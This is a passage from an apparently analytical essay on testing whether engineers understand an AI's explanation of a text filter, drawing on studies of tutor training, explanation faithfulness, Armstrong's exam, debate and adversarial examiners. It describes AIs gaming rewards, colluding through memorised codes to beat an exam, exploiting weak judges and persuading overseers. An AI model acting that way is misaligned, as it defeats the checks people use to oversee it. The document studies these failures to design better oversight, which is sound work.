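Including audit reports in a test isn't enough to catch an engineer who is wrong about all of them. Even in the group where 1 document in 10 is an audit report, she gets an average of only five out of 50 wrong if she makes no other mistakes. She then passes 62% of the time with a pass mark of 90%, and 99% of the time with a pass mark of 80%.

The examiner therefore needs to count the wrong answers and look into each one. If the engineer says she misread the document, the error was probably a slip. If she says, "It isn't spam, so I assumed the filter would keep it," the explanation has misled her, and the examiner should collect similar documents and run the filter on them.

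Comparing engineers' answers helps to tell the two apart. If each engineer slips on 2% of questions, independently of the others, the chance that three engineers all slip on a given document is 8 in a million. When all three get it wrong, the likely cause is something they have in common, such as the explanation.

But the test covers more documents if each engineer gets different ones. If 20 engineers all answer questions about the same 100 random documents, the chance that the sample includes no audit reports is still 61%. If each gets a different 100, the test covers 2,000 documents and the chance falls below 1 in 20,000. Each audit report then goes to only one engineer, though, so her mistake looks like a slip. To tell the two apart, the examiner can give every document that drew a wrong answer to the other engineers. With a 2% slip rate, there will be about 50 of these, 40 from slips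 and ten that are audit reports. The other engineers will get most of the 40 right and nearly all of the ten wrong.

### A tutor tested with its words hidden

If an AI's training rewarded it for readers' answers to held-out questions, those questions could also change how it learns to explain. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tried this with a mathematics tutor in *The Assistance Dilemma*. In the 2025 tutor experiment, giving the student the answer had raised the reward, because the student could still read it during the test. Macina and colleagues changed the test so that this no longer worked.

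Their tutor and student were both language models. For each problem that the tutor would teach, another model wrote a near-transfer question, a new problem with the same solution structure. One taught problem asked for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, and its near-transfer question asked the same about 34,034, where the answer is 50. The researchers used 8,671 such pairs, and each round of training went as follows:

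1. The student's success rate on the near-transfer question came from 16 attempts made without any teaching.
2. The tutor discussed the taught problem with the student.
3. A program replaced each of the tutor's messages with the word "(hidden)", so the student could see only what it had written itself.
4. The student attempted the near-transfer question 16 times.

The student's gain was the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

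gain = (success rate after − success rate before) / (1 − success rate before)

A rise from 25% to 40% gives a gain of 0.2. If the success rate fell, the gain was the plain difference.

The tutor received this gain as its reward, reduced if its messages or private reasoning ran too long, only if a language model judge found that everything it stated was correct and that it had not given away the solution. Naming the key method before the student had tried anything counted as giving away the solution, even if the tutor phrased it as a question. A tutor that failed either condition got −0.2, however much the student had gained.

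To find out what each part contributed, Macina and colleagues trained a small tutor with the full recipe and three others with one part removed from each, then tested all four on 494 new problems. The last column of the table shows how often an automatic scorer rated the tutor's reply higher than a human teacher's in a separate set of dialogues.

| Training | Gain on the new problem | Dialogues where the tutor handed over the solution | Preferred to a human teacher |
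|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without near-transfer questions | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

Without the two conditions, the tutor handed over the solution about twice as often, and the student gained practically as much. The new problem and the hidden words meant the tutor was no longer rewarded for handing over the solution, but they didn't penalize it for doing so. Macina and colleagues write that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". Only the penalty gave the tutor a reason to stop, and even with the penalty it handed over the solution in almost a third of dialogues.

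The near-transfer question guards against tutors passing answers through the student's messages, which stay visible when the tutor's are hidden. During development, the researchers saw tutors state the answer and ask the student to repeat it. If the test uses the problem they just discussed, the student can copy that answer, which may be why the tutor trained with such a test gave away the solution in 47% of dialogues despite the penalty. Repeating "53" doesn't help the student find the factors of 34,034, although repeating a method would. An engineer who rewords the AI's summary in a teach-back produces notes much like the student's repeated answers.

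The effect of hiding the tutor's words is harder to interpret. The tutor trained without this hiding gave away the solution in only 13% of dialogues. But 27% of its messages couldn't give anything away, because it had used up its allowance on private reasoning and the student received an empty message. In addition, 40% of its dialogues stopped early for lack of space.

The student's gain was also a poor measure of teaching quality. An untrained model that gave away the solution in 93% of dialogues still produced a gain of 0.14, while the best tutor produced 0.29. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain came from the student's own attempts, and they rely on other benchmarks to compare tutors. A company that compares explanations by held-out scores could also find little difference between a good one and a bad one, so somebody should read the explanations too.

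Training also made the largest tutor stop asking the student to work independently, since the benefit would have come only after the test. An AI whose reward depends on a test given right after the reading might likewise stop including advice that helps engineers months later, such as how to check the filter after retraining it.

The figures may not carry over to people. Each version in the table comes from a single training run of a small model, and all the problems were mathematical. A language model also loses the tutor's words completely when they are hidden, whereas an engineer remembers much of what she has read. For the filter, the question about handbags would be a near-transfer question, and "it drops spam" is enough to answer it correctly.

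### Predicting the effect of a change

Changing the case can move a prediction test further from what the explanation taught. If the AI says the filter dropped a page because its phrases repeat, the examiner can ask whether the filter would keep the page if the repeats were rewritten. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. In their experiments, a language model answers a question and explains its answer, and then a person or an LLM simulator predicts the model's answer to a changed question.

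Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, introduced this test for free-text explanations. They asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. Readers would expect it to answer yes for pork belly too, but it answered no. On a set of yes-or-no questions, when the explanation seemed to settle a changed version of the question, readers' inferences matched the model's answers only about 80% of the time. How plausible people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated (about 0.02) with how well it predicted the model's answers. Chen and colleagues studied models that are now old, and they didn't measure how well people would have predicted the answers without an explanation.

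The most favourable results come from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which made that comparison for 18 newer models. The models answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. For each changed question, the researchers used another real record that differed from the original in at most two features, such as age. Five simulators predicted the model's answer with and without its explanation. The explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the simulators' unaided accuracy and a perfect score. Raising accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, closes 30% of the gap.

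But Mayne and colleagues found that in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it avoided active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The models had no clear incentive to misdescribe their reasons in these experiments, and Mayne and colleagues leave open how explanations would fare if the models had one.

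Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used such a test as a training reward. In one experiment they planted cues in questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, and rewarded a model when its written reasoning let a simulator predict how the model would answer without the cue. This raised the simulator's score by about 35 points. The score combines how often the simulator detects that a cue changed the answer with how often it correctly predicts that a cue didn't. In another experiment, with more general changes to the questions, training raised the simulator's accuracy by about two points. The two figures use different measures and aren't directly comparable, but the researchers also saw no transfer from one kind of change to the other.

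The same limit appeared within the planted cues. For one large model, training doubled the score on new cues that favoured an answer, from 35% to 70%. The score rose only from 53% to 57% on cues that argued against an answer, which were a different kind of cue from those used in training. For some of the general changes, the model's answers became easier to predict without its reasoning, so a higher score didn't always mean the explanations had improved.

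Only one study compared people's predictions before and after reading the model's explanations, and it found very little improvement. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to changed yes-or-no questions. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which may be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that increase could come from seeing the question a second time. If engineers respond the same way, their confidence after reading will be a poor guide to their accuracy.

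In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied surprising model behaviour in realistic conversations. One model said that randomNum(10, 2) returned numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returned 2 to 11. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when an AI investigator renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers trained models to explain such behaviour, using the investigator's explanations as examples. On new cases, the trained models' explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these were often wrong.

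### Why the results disagree

The same explanation can help one reader and harm another. Suppose an explanation points to the right answer for 80% of changed documents, and engineers always follow it. An engineer who would have got 60% right unaided improves to 80%, while one who would have got 90% right falls to 80%. This probably explains much of what Karvonen and colleagues found, since a strong simulator can work out more from the conversation alone. Hong and Roth also tested two language models, and explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 31 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. The company should therefore test explanations on engineers as able as those who will decide whether to use the filter, and record their predictions before they read any explanation.

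The choice of changed questions also matters. Mayne and colleagues used neighbouring records, where a reason such as the patient's age often still applies. They argue that earlier studies sometimes used changed questions that were too different from the originals. One explanation in the 2023 study compared the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and the changed question was about a pea and a dollar bill. To answer it, a reader has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

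Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, selected behaviour because it was unexpected, and their wrong options were changes that the investigator had thought promising enough to test. Hase and Potts kept only the general changes for which the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer. Explanations thus seem to help most when a model behaves as its stated reason suggests, and much less when its behaviour is surprising. Dropping audit reports is surprising behaviour for a filter, so the favourable results are weak evidence that the filter's explanation would help an engineer predict it.

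Small changes also produce only documents similar to the original. If the examiner starts with an advert for watches and changes one or two features at a time, she may learn a lot about prices and repeated phrases without producing anything like an audit report. She also needs to start from documents of other types, such as a company's annual report.

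## Who writes the questions, and what they know

An examiner who learned about the filter from the AI's explanation will probably think of adverts rather than those other types of document. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, designed an exam in which the teaching AI has no influence over the question.

### Armstrong's exam

Armstrong wanted an AI to give people real understanding, which takes more than true statements. In *True understanding comes from passing exams*, he imagines an AI that truthfully says a plan will reduce cancer but doesn't mention that this is because everyone will be dead. Another true statement, about the ratios of several obscure proteins, would mean little even to an expert. He proposes rewarding the AI for preparing a person to answer questions about what it has learned. The exam needs a second AI and works like this:

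1. Both AIs start with the same information, which gives them the same probabilities, P, for everything the exam might cover.
2. The organisers assemble a very large set of yes-or-no questions. Given P, the answer to each is close to a coin toss. The set also contains the negation of every question, so exactly half of the correct answers are "yes".
3. The first AI receives new evidence and updates its probabilities to P′.
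4. It talks to a person and tries to get her to understand P′.
5. The organisers draw one question at random.
6. The second AI, which still knows only P and has no contact with the person, puts the question into terms she is likely to understand.
7. She answers yes or no, and both AIs get a reward if she is right.

Holding the exam after every conversation would be tedious, so it happens only with a small probability, ε, and without warning. The first AI can't tell which conversations will be followed by an exam, so it has to teach properly in all of them.

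Most of these rules block a particular way of cheating. If 99% of the answers were "no", the first AI could simply tell the person to always say "no". If the second AI knew the answer, it could hint at it in the wording of the question. If it could talk to her at length, it could find out what the first AI had told her, work out the answer and tell her what to say.

The surprise exam is a way to motivate the AI, but it provides little information about any particular person. With ε at 1%, a company with 20 engineers would have an 82% chance of testing none of them. To know whether these engineers understand its filter, the company has to test each of them.

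Armstrong argues that nobody can memorise the answers to billions of questions, so the person has to carry away something much shorter from which she can work them out. He expects this to be a kind of understanding. The second AI can't do the work for her because it doesn't know the answers.

### How much she would have to memorise

The claim about memory is right if the answers have nothing to do with one another. To get a share a of N unrelated yes-or-no questions right, a person needs at least this many bits of information:

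N × (1 − H(a)), where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

Guessing gets half of the questions right and requires no information. But getting 60% of a billion questions right requires about 29 million bits, far more than anyone could memorise from a conversation.

But answers about a real system are usually related. A billion questions about individual documents might all depend on how the filter treats ten types of document, in which case ten facts would answer them all. The exam's resistance to gaming depends on how many separate facts determine the answers, and adding questions doesn't necessarily increase that number.

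The rule that P must leave each answer open excludes questions that everybody can answer, such as whether a spam filter drops an advert for cut-price watches, so an engineer can't use them to build up a high score. But the rule also excludes questions about faults that nobody expected, such as the filter dropping the audit reports. Someone who knows only that this is a spam filter might give a 2% chance that it drops an audit report, which is too far from 50% for the question to count as open. The questions that remain are about borderline cases, such as a newsletter full of special offers.

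An examiner could avoid this by asking about pairs. She runs the filter on many ordinary documents and matches each one it drops with one it keeps. Then she asks, "The filter drops exactly one of these two. Is it the first?" Swapping the documents gives the negated question. An engineer who believes the filter drops only spam expects it to keep both and has to guess, while one who knows about the tables will usually be right.

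### A memorised code

Even if the person does remember something short, it may not be understanding. One commenter suggested that the first AI could give her a compressed lookup table. The reply was that she would have to use the table in her head, and understanding helps people do that. This seems true of complicated methods, since people remember reasons more easily than arbitrary strings. But the engineer's unexplained rule about tables is also short and predicts well, and she doesn't understand the filter.

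A more serious objection involves both AIs. Suppose they both sort documents into the same ten types in the same order. The first AI has the engineer memorise a row of ten coloured balls, red for each type the filter drops and blue for each type it keeps. The exam question is about audit reports, which are type seven. The second AI doesn't know the answer, but it can write, "Is the seventh ball red?" The engineer answers correctly without learning that the question was about audit reports.

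As Armstrong intended, the second AI has passed on nothing about the answer, but it has told her how to look the answer up, which is enough. The commenter who raised this imagined a memory palace, a technique for remembering items by picturing them in a familiar building. Armstrong conceded that the trick could work if people could and would use it. But he thought it brittle, because both AIs need to know the exact sequence, and people might break it by making the AIs less certain about each other. He called it a big unknown whether memorised data would beat something like understanding once there were more than a billion questions.

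Armstrong's exam requires the two AIs to start with the same information, which makes it harder to stop them from using a code. Another commenter suggested using a copy of the first AI, taken before it saw the new evidence, as the second AI. The copy would meet this requirement, but it would also be the system best able to guess which code the first AI would choose. This conflicts with Armstrong's remedy for codes, which requires the two AIs to be unsure of each other.

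The company could show each question to a colleague who has never talked to the explainer and ask what it means. This check would immediately catch "Is the seventh ball red?" It might miss a subtler code, such as the second AI writing "discard" for some types of document and "remove" for others. Having someone else reword every question would probably break most such codes.

### Questions that miss what matters

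A commenter also objected that most of the differences between P and P′ might be insignificant to people. The person could do well on questions drawn from all the differences and still not know which ones matter most. Armstrong agreed that this was a problem.

He returned to it four months later in *Understanding the important facts* (2017). His design rewarded the AI as much for teaching people about air pressure in Antarctica as for teaching them whether any free humans existed. He therefore suggested a definition: a person understands the important facts about a world if no short statement would both improve her understanding and radically change her opinion of that world. His example of a statement that would do both is an AI admitting that it forgot to mention that everyone is under the influence of brain slugs.

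Suppose an engineer is ready to approve the filter, then learns that it drops reports of AI systems failing audits. If that changes her mind, she didn't understand the important facts, whatever she scored on the test.

Armstrong amended the test because a true statement can also mislead. Under the amendment, if a short statement would change the engineer's opinion but further true statements would change it back, she still counts as understanding. For example, the brain slugs might turn out to be a popular kind of hat. I think the amendment makes the test too easy to pass. A persuasive AI could truthfully tell the engineer that audit reports make up only half a percent of ordinary documents. If that reassures her, she counts as having understood the filter even before she was reassured. With or without the amendment, somebody also has to think of the statement about audit reports in the first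 place.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could build the set of questions, because a program has to generate an enormous number of precise questions that people can understand only with an explanation. The only examples the commenter could think of were questions like whether the 2,356th number in a simulation will exceed 21.783 at a certain time, and it is hard to see how to put that in plain terms.

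Keep-or-drop questions are easy to generate, but engineers already understand them, so the second AI has nothing to do. Questions about what a model will lack after training on the filtered text need more explaining, but nobody could produce a billion of them because each answer requires training runs.

The same commenter noticed that the exam depends on some other safeguard to stop the AI from interfering with the person's mind. A correct answer earns the same score however the AI brings it about. For the engineer, persuasion is the more likely danger, since an AI could teach her accurate facts about the filter and still talk her into approving it.

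### What independence requires

The explainer shouldn't see the question-writer's questions, drafts or earlier tests. The question-writer should draft her questions before she reads the explanation.

Armstrong also keeps the new evidence from his second AI, so that it can't hint at the answer. But somebody who doesn't know how the filter behaves can't choose questions about its surprising behaviour. A company can avoid both problems by splitting the work between two people. One studies the filter, chooses the questions and records the answers. The other, who hasn't seen the answers, asks the engineers the questions.

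They should also have separate incentives. Both of Armstrong's AIs gain when the person answers correctly, so the second AI has a reason to cooperate with any code it can guess. A human examiner can have the same incentive if failing engineers would delay a release she is responsible for. At a minimum, her pay and standing shouldn't depend on how many pass. She could also be rewarded when engineers fail, but that would create other problems.

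The writer needs access to the method itself. If she has only the AI's description of the filter, she can word her questions differently, but she can't find anything the description leaves out. She should be able to run the filter on documents of her choice, read its code and look at the labelled examples it learned from.

### Where the answers come from

Independent questions help little if the answer key comes from the explainer. In Armstrong's exam, the correct answer is presumably whatever P′ implies, since he thinks getting an AI to report a formal property of its own model is the easier part. The person therefore passes if she agrees with the AI, even where the AI is wrong. That may be acceptable if the aim is to convey what an AI believes, but the company wants its engineers to know what the filter does.

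As with the misleading physics video, an answer key taken from the explanation gives marks for false beliefs. If a test includes 20 audit reports, an engineer who believes the explanation gets 20 marks for them, and a colleague who has read the dropped documents gets none. A key made by running the filter reverses these scores.

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by having seven language models write and take tests in mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's score on its own test by the average score of all seven, then compared this ratio with the same ratio on tests written by people. The ratio was higher on the models' own tests, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that was exactly average on the human-written mathematics test would therefore typically score about 10% above average on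 its own.

The researchers estimate that wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of this bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. Topic choice and wording style accounted for the rest. When the researchers kept the human questions and replaced only the key with the model's own answers, the model's ratio rose by 0.092 in mathematics. A model that makes a mistake when it writes the key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test.

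In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers as the key for grading many others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever the key was wrong. The engineer who had read the dropped documents would lose marks in the same way.

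Having another model mark the answers doesn't remove the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, marked against a key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A model that marks engineers' teach-back answers might favour those that sound like its own account of the filter.

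For keep-or-drop questions, running the filter to get the answers avoids these problems, as long as the AI that wrote the explanation doesn't control the run. If that AI also wrote the program that feeds in the test documents and records the results, the company is still relying on the AI for the answer key. Someone else should write that program and use the same version of the filter that the company plans to use.

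But running the filter can't show whether losing the audit reports is acceptable. To mark answers to that question, the company needs people who form their own judgement before reading the AI's account and write down what a good answer would contain before marking any.

### A copy of the explainer

A copy of the explainer is the cheapest question-writer, and it may understand the filter better than anyone else. But if the explainer left out the audit reports because it missed them, the copy will probably miss them too.

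Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with combining research results. Ten papers might each suggest that a new AI is safe, but if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, together they provide much weaker evidence than ten independent results. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make the same mistakes because the agents share internal parameters, training data and training pressures. If the explanation, the questions and the answer key all come from copies of one model, a single omission can appear in all three, and the engineers' results will not reveal it.

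Asking the copy for variety may not help much. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write translation tests and told them to vary the topics, lengths and styles. The study mostly used languages such as Bemba and Aymara, because all three models did almost perfectly on more widely used ones. Each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when the topics differed.

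On average, each of the three models also ranked higher on its own test than on the tests written by the other two. The advantage was 0.09 to 0.24 places when an independent program marked the translations, and 0.26 to 0.55 places when the model that wrote the test also did the marking. In the second case, each model ranked itself first.

In these experiments, the same model wrote and took the test. An engineer has only the knowledge the AI has given her in common with it, so the results don't predict how much her score would rise. They do suggest that a copy of the AI asked for 200 varied questions about the filter will produce many versions of the same few questions.

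### A different model

If a model from another company writes the questions, it may still share the first model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, compared with 33% and 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, so better models may still miss each other's errors.

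Newer measurements show the same pattern. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, out of all pairs of answers in which at least one was wrong. They then adjusted the result so that 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

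They also measured how different the models were by checking how much space a file-compression program saved when it compressed two models' answers to open-ended prompts together. The adjusted agreement fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. It barely changed with differences in the answers' meaning (0.141 and 0.139). So a company can probably reduce shared mistakes, but not eliminate them, by choosing a model that writes very differently from the explainer. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether choosing models this way makes a group of models more reliable.

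The overlap was even larger in rough numerical estimation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models and 0.906 between two attempts by the same model. At 0.591, averaging 30 answers is worth about as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones. Unlike Kim and colleagues, it found no clear sign that models from the same family shared more errors than other models did.

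The correlation between the explainer and the question-writer affects how often both overlook the same fault. Suppose each of them overlooks a certain kind of fault with probability p, and r is the correlation between their oversights:

P(both overlook it) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If p is 20% and they are independent, both overlook it 4% of the time. This rises to 13% when r is 0.591 and 18% when r is 0.906. On these figures, a different model is better than a copy but much worse than an independent examiner. The figures are only illustrative, because small models' errors in estimating numbers may be more or less correlated than a large model's oversights when examining a filter.

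Using several models helps more with finding questions than with deciding which answers are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

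If the models voted on whether to include a question about audit reports, they would probably reject it, since most of them wouldn't recognize its relevance. If the examiner instead keeps every topic that any model proposes, only one model has to propose audit reports. She then gets the answers by running the filter on documents of each type, so they don't depend on a vote either.

### People

Human experts didn't learn from the explainer's training data, and they can know things about the company that no model has been given. But they also share blind spots. If the AI learned to explain by pleasing reviewers, its remaining omissions are ones that people like those reviewers tend to miss. Five engineers from the team that ordered the filter will mostly have the same picture of what a spam filter does, so a sixth won't add much.

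The company would do better to choose question-writers based on what text they would mind the filter removing. An AI auditor might ask within minutes whether the filter keeps audit reports, even if she knows little about how filters work. A translator might ask about languages other than English, and a doctor about case reports. They should write their questions before seeing the explanation, because "it drops spam" sounds like an answer to all of them. The engineers who will take the test shouldn't write it. They would know the questions, and Yuan and colleagues also cite two studies in which people did better on tests they had written themselves.

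People are too slow to write thousands of questions, but they can name the types of document they care about. A program can then collect examples of each type, and the filter supplies the answers. A type that nobody names may go untested, so the examiner should also include some documents that the filter dropped but a separate spam detector would have kept.

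## Examiners who try to make the examinee fail

If none of the company's question-writers thinks of audit reports, an adversarial examiner may find what they missed. The company rewards this examiner, which may be a person or an AI system, for each question that exposes a lack of understanding. For keep-or-drop questions, the examiner must find a document on which the engineer's prediction differs from the filter's output.

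### Searching for a wrong prediction

An examiner who draws ordinary documents at random estimates how often the engineer is wrong, which is 0.5% of the time if she believes the filter drops only spam. An adversarial examiner looks for the kind of document on which the engineer does worst, in this case audit reports, which she gets wrong every time.

Shu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, proposed such an examiner for image-recognition programs. They imagine testing a self-driving car on a million pictures of normal conditions and one with a baby in front of the car. A program that never brakes would get only one picture wrong.

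In their experiment, the examiner could change the lighting and camera position in computer-drawn pictures of objects, and it chose each new picture using the results so far. The researchers started with the objects that the programs recognised most confidently. One program, AlexNet, at first gave the correct answer an average probability of 64%, but this fell to 2% after 500 rounds of searching. For a stronger program, ResNet34, the average fell from 69% to 13%.

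No engineer will answer 500 questions about variations on one document, so the examiner has to do most of its searching without her. It could proceed like this:

1. Run the filter on a million ordinary documents. It drops 5,000 audit reports.
2. Give an LLM simulator the AI's explanation and have it predict the filter's decision on each document.
3. Collect the documents where the prediction was wrong. If the simulator also mistakes 1% of the documents for spam, there are about 15,000 of these, and a third are audit reports.
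4. Ask the engineer about documents from this collection.
5. Whenever she gets one wrong, ask about similar documents until it is clear what they have in common.

Eight questions from the collection have a 96% chance of including an audit report. With random sampling, the examiner needed 598 questions for a 95% chance. But the search works only if the simulator makes the engineer's mistakes. If the simulator guesses from general knowledge that filters often drop tables, it will predict the audit reports correctly, and they won't appear in the collection.

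### Why this might defeat coaching

If the examiner earns its reward by finding the gaps that an explanation leaves, the explainer can get an engineer through the exam only by closing them. This argument has four premises:

- The examiner can find the gap.
- It can demonstrate the gap with a fact, so the result doesn't depend on persuading anyone.
- It doesn't cooperate with the explainer.
- Its questions are fair, so people who understand the method can pass.

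The examiner may fail to find the gap because it is less capable than the explainer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) discuss this problem for a related scheme, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. They want the two to be about equally strong, because a much stronger AI might tell lies that the other can't refute. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studied such mismatches in four games, including debate. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate did best for a given gap in skill, but every scheme succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. A copy of the explainer would be equally strong, but it might also have missed the audit reports.

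The examiner does have the advantage of going second, after the explainer has committed itself in writing. A toy experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests that this commitment matters. Two programs, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, took turns revealing six pixels of a handwritten digit to a third program, which had to identify it. The program arguing for the true digit won 88.9% of the time when its opponent had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the opponent. The company should therefore insist on specific claims such as "The filter drops only spam", which one audit report can refute, rather than "The filter mostly targets low-quality text", which commits the AI to very little.

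Even if the examiner finds a gap, there may be no available experiment that can demonstrate it. Suppose the examiner claims that a model trained on the filtered text will be worse at helping with failed audits. Checking this takes two training runs, and the difference might appear only in a model too large for the company to train twice. If the explainer denies the claim, somebody has to decide which AI is more convincing, so persuasion can again affect the result. Irving and colleagues point out that two AIs can't usefully debate the result of a coin toss if nobody ever reveals the coin. Then an engineer's best answer may be "nobody knows without a training run", and she should get credit for it.

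An explainer and an examiner may cooperate if both gain from a pass. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both AIs when both seem honest, but rejected this because the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. In their design, one AI's gain is always the other's loss. This gives the AIs a reason to compete but doesn't guarantee that they will. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* assumes that they do in its simple form of debate, and lists this as a limitation.

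The company can test an examiner by removing a known fact from a good explanation and checking whether the examiner finds the gap. An examiner that finds only five of 20 such gaps is probably too weak. One that finds all 20 can find gaps of that kind, but it might still be cooperating with the explainer if it can tell the planted gaps from the explainer's own.

### Exams that fail people who understand

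The same reward encourages unfair questions. The examiner might hide an advert in a 300-page court transcript and give the engineer 90 seconds. Or it might find a newsletter that the filter drops but would keep if one comma were missing. Someone who understands the filter well could get both wrong. Shu and colleagues avoided this by allowing only changes to a picture that would not alter how people label it. The company could similarly accept a question only if people who have studied the filter's code can work out the answer in the time allowed.

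An examiner may also learn to fool whoever marks the answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one language model solved mathematics problems, a critic model criticized its solutions and a weaker model judged the exchange. Without a critic, the solver quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Training with the critic largely prevented this, but the paper warns that the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead if the solver and critic are not limited. This is another reason to mark keep-or-drop answers by running the filter.

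In a live exam, the examiner can talk people out of correct answers. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, 22 students watched a video of a staged theft. Four weeks later, a trainee barrister questioned them and tried to change their testimony on four points, and 73% changed at least one answer. Lawyers may ask leading questions, such as "You couldn't really see his face, could you?" An examiner who asks, "Surely a spam filter would keep a company's annual report?" may be measuring how easily the engineer gives way.

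Suppose half of 200 engineers understand the filter, and a harsh exam passes 50% of those who understand it and 5% of the others. The earlier formula gives the chance that an engineer who passed understands the filter:

P(understands | pass) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.91

A pass is therefore strong evidence of understanding, but 50 engineers who understand the filter also fail. The table compares this exam with the ordinary test from the earlier example and with an exam made up mostly of trick questions.

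| | Ordinary test | Harsh exam | Trick questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of those who understand | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Pass rate of the others | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that someone who passed understands | 82% | 91% | 67% |
| Chance that someone who failed understands | 11% | 34% | 49% |

A harder exam isn't necessarily better evidence of understanding. When an exam uses trick questions, very few people pass, but a pass is weaker evidence than a pass on the ordinary test.

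Letting people retake the harsh exam once with new questions would help if those who understand fail mostly through bad luck. If the results of the two attempts are independent, 75% of those who understand pass at least once, compared with about 10% of those who don't. The exam then rejects 25 engineers who understand instead of 50, and there is still an 88% chance that someone who passes understands.

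### A control group with a trusted teacher

In practice the company doesn't know who understands the filter, so it can't calculate these pass rates from the exam results. As with audit items, it needs a comparison with people the AI can't have coached. It randomly assigns some engineers to learn from a teacher it trusts, such as a colleague who has spent weeks studying the filter, and the rest to learn from the AI's explanation. Both groups take the same exam, and the examiner doesn't know who is in which group.

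If 90% of the teacher's group pass and only 50% of the AI's group do, the questions are probably fair and the AI's explanation leaves something out. If half of each group pass, the questions may be unfair, or both groups may have missed the same thing.

The company could also base the examiner's reward for each question on this comparison:

reward = share of the AI's group who get it wrong − share of the teacher's group who get it wrong

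A trick question that 70% of each group gets wrong scores 0. A question about an audit report that 95% of the AI's group and 10% of the teacher's group get wrong scores 0.85. This scoring rewards the examiner for finding what the AI's explanation left out rather than for confusing people.

This fails badly if the trusted teacher has also missed the audit reports. Both groups then get the question wrong, and the examiner learns to stop asking the most important question. Somebody should therefore check the questions that both groups get wrong. If the teacher can work out why the filter dropped a document once she sees its decision, the question was fair and she had missed something.

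A more complicated method may have no such teacher, because only the AI has worked out how the method behaves. The company could still test the examiner on an older method that people designed. This would show whether the examiner tends to ask trick questions, but not whether its questions about the new method are fair.

### An examiner that doesn't react to the answers

An examiner can press people without leading them. Cho (2026), in *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor*, built an AI agent meant to do this while questioning physics students about Newton's three laws for about six minutes. A correct answer alone isn't supposed to be enough for a student to pass. The agent isn't strictly an adversarial examiner, though, because it isn't rewarded when a student fails.

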